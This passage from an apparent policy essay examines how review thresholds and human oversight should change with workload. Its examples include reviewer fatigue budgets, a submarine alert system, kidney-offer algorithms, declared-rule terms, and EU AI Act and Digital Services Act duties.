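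To set the budget, the operator needs to know the workload at which reviewers start to miss things. The Gradient Institute's report recommends evaluating past cases with plenty of time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. An operator could repeat this at several workloads and set the budget below the point where the gap starts to widen. The report also lists warning signs to track, including the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

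The Gradient Institute recommends the budget but doesn't test it, and Turan's fatigue model supports it only under an assumed fatigue curve. A budget also can't make reviewers better than they are when fresh. In Anthropic's trial, testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so limiting session length would have left most of the problem in place. The added delay may also lead impatient users to switch off the permission prompts.

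### An alert threshold that depends on load and exposure

A busy reviewer may need fewer alerts, but the busiest hours can also be the most dangerous. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes an alert system that treats workload and danger separately. Its example is a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices alongside other duties. A warning about hidden malicious software can appear in the same list as a notice about old printer firmware, and after enough false alarms the technician may stop looking at the list.

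The system would estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load. It would estimate exposure to attack from activity on external connections. The two estimates together would guide the threshold:

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | The technician reviews more alerts directly | The threshold falls |
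| High load | The threshold rises for low-value alerts only | The decision depends on the alert's importance and whether the crew can reach experts on shore |

The last case is the hardest because a lower threshold sends more alerts to a technician who has less time. Lowering it helps only if the shore team can take some of the alerts or the technician can drop other work.

As safeguards, Conklin and colleagues have the system keep every alert that the software handled alone and require people to periodically review a sample of them. An auditor could use those records for a below-threshold test. The design is untested, and it rests on the hypothesis that data about the surroundings can predict when people review less well. An operator could start by comparing the load estimate with reviewers' results on seeded cases, without letting the estimate change any thresholds.

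### Faster offers for hard-to-place kidneys

A published rule could replace some of the discretion that organ procurement organizations use when they leave the official list. The Sliding Scale AdaptiVe Expedited (SAVE) algorithm, developed by Masoud Barah, Vikram Kilambi and Sanjay Mehrotra, flags kidneys at high risk of going unused and offers them to several patients at once. It adjusts as the share of unused kidneys changes. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Adaptive Algorithm Aims to Reduce Kidney Discards and Improve Transplant Access* (2026), it could cut non-use in half. About 28% of recovered kidneys went unused in the first half of 2025, so halving that rate would bring it to about 14%.

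The estimate comes from a computer model of the national system, and the algorithm has yet to be piloted. US law on the order of offers may also be an obstacle to using it. Even if the algorithm works, an auditor would need a record of each adjustment it makes, because otherwise two similar kidneys could be treated differently for no visible reason.

An earlier simulation, *Evaluation of Opening Offers Early for Deceased Donor Kidneys* (2024), used a fixed trigger. Among kidneys with poor scores on a donor risk index, 55% went unused. Opening offers to local hospitals after ten hours lowered that share to 38%, and opening them after five hours lowered it to 30%. Opening offers nationally after the same delays lowered it to 11% and 6%, respectively.

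These gains are far larger than any seen from the real exceptions. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), a federal official even described an organization that had relied heavily on out-of-sequence offers and had fewer unused kidneys after it went back to following the list in spring 2025. One organization is weak evidence, but it is a reason to pilot these rules before adopting them nationally.

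Faster offers also move work onto transplant teams. In simulations, *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* found that small batches of offers caused long delays and large ones produced many unnecessary offers. Choosing the batch size separately for each kidney cut the average placement time from 17.3 hours to 1.59 hours and kept the number of unnecessary offers low.

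In *Out of Sequence Offers*, Ashlagi and Roth (2026) propose re-ranking patients by a published method after each refusal. The new ranking would include information learned since the first one, such as a poor biopsy result. Each offer would go to the patient at the top of the current list, so no organization would skip patients at its own discretion.

Refusals could provide an early trigger. Hospitals often decline a kidney for several of their patients at once, which suggests a problem with the kidney. Ashlagi and Roth cite data showing an overall non-use rate of 28%. The rate was 35% after one such group refusal before surgeons recovered the organ, and 88% after five. After a refusal for a single patient, it was only 12%. But if group refusals became an official trigger, a hospital might refuse more often in the hope of getting the kidney for a patient lower on its list.

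They also warn against always choosing the hospital most likely to accept, since a small number of hospitals already receive most out-of-sequence kidneys. One alternative is to offer the kidney to several hospitals at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts it. The drawback is that surgeons may assess and accept a kidney that then goes elsewhere. The United Kingdom opens offers to every centre after a few refusals for reasons related to the organ, but it has only 12 centres, compared with more than 200 in the United States.

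### A trigger that the system records

A rule that changes under set conditions can be audited only if the system records when those conditions are met. An OPTN committee proposed treating any kidney as hard to place once it had spent six hours in cold storage. The network's data advisers objected that a kidney's time in cold storage when it was offered was "not knowable in the current system", so nobody could audit the rule.

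The kidney committee answered, according to the OPTN minutes, that the matching system calculates cold time continuously and logs the time of every electronic offer, response and bypass. Later entries do not overwrite those timestamps. This answers part of the objection, but the calculation starts from a time that staff report, organizations have up to 30 days to enter a bypass, and many of the important offers are made by telephone. A call to a favoured hospital may leave no record of when it took place.

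For this reason, one committee member wanted to require electronic offers. Another, whose hospital gets 70% to 80% of its kidney transplants through open offers, warned that a blanket requirement could leave more kidneys unused, because a surgeon on the phone may accept a kidney that a coordinator would decline. Adding a button that records the main offer in the system and places an automated call might satisfy both members, if hospitals respond to the automated call as quickly as they do to a person.

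The committee's full proposal would also have covered kidneys that met two clinical criteria. Even so, only 48% of the transplants that an older definition counted as out of sequence would have qualified. Organizations would therefore have had to stop making about half their exceptions or keep making them outside the published rule.

Ashlagi and Roth's method has a similar gap. The national data omit the times of the main offers and open offers that nobody accepts, so the network would have to start recording both before anyone could fully check the new rankings.

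### What a declared rule should state

A declared rule should have six terms. Here they are for the monitor with 50 daily reviews:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 1,000 items arrive in a day, by the server's own count |
| Size of change | The cutoff rises just enough to keep flags to 50, but never above 0.975 |
| Approver | A named risk officer who does not control the staffing budget |
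| Expiry | The rule lapses after 14 days unless the approver renews it with new evidence |
| Notice | The operator tells staff at once and publishes the dates and direction of the change |
| Log | The system records each item's score, the cutoff, the load and the decision, and nobody can edit earlier entries |

The ceiling on the change matters because outsiders can influence some triggers. A spammer could flood this monitor to raise its cutoff, but could not push it past 0.975. Above 2,000 arrivals, the operator would have to add reviewers or hold the extra items. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from their load estimate partly because an attacker might manipulate those signals.

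Expiry dates prevent an emergency setting from becoming permanent by neglect, as may have happened with Meta's thresholds. Stating in advance what would end the rule early also helps. OPTN's *Accelerated placement of hard-to-place kidneys* describes a trial for kidneys with a KDPI of 75% or higher. OPTN would compare kidney use before and during the trial and stop if it saw harm, such as more early transplant failures than expected. In a notice, OPTN told patients that the trial is short-term and does not permanently change the allocation policy.

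Idaho's experience with crisis standards showed that notice has to reach the people who apply the standard as well as those affected by it. Publishing an exact cutoff could help offenders stay just below it, so an operator could give the cutoff to its regulator immediately and publish it after the rule expires.

### What current law requires

European law covers only some of these terms. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but as Naito points out, such mandates do not specify how review capacity should keep pace with volume. The Act also requires these systems to log events automatically, and operators generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not expressly require a log that nobody can overwrite.

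Many gatekeepers fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes software for triaging emergency patients, but not ordinary content moderation or approval gates for coding agents. Its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so operators should check when the duties apply to their systems.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more notice. Online platforms must explain their moderation methods in their terms, tell users about significant changes to those terms, and give reasons when they remove a post, including whether they used automation. They must also publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. Smaller companies are exempt from some of these duties. The duty to announce changes might not apply if a platform moves a classifier's cutoff without changing its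 terms.

The same law bars platforms from deciding internal appeals solely by automated means. For users it covers, this prohibits deciding an appeal by a classifier score alone, as happened with the Al-Shifa video.

Neither law expressly requires an operator to state what load triggers a change in standards, limit the size of the change, name its approver or set an expiry date. The US bank examination manual comes closer to addressing the underlying problem by telling examiners to check whether staffing alone determines the number of alerts.
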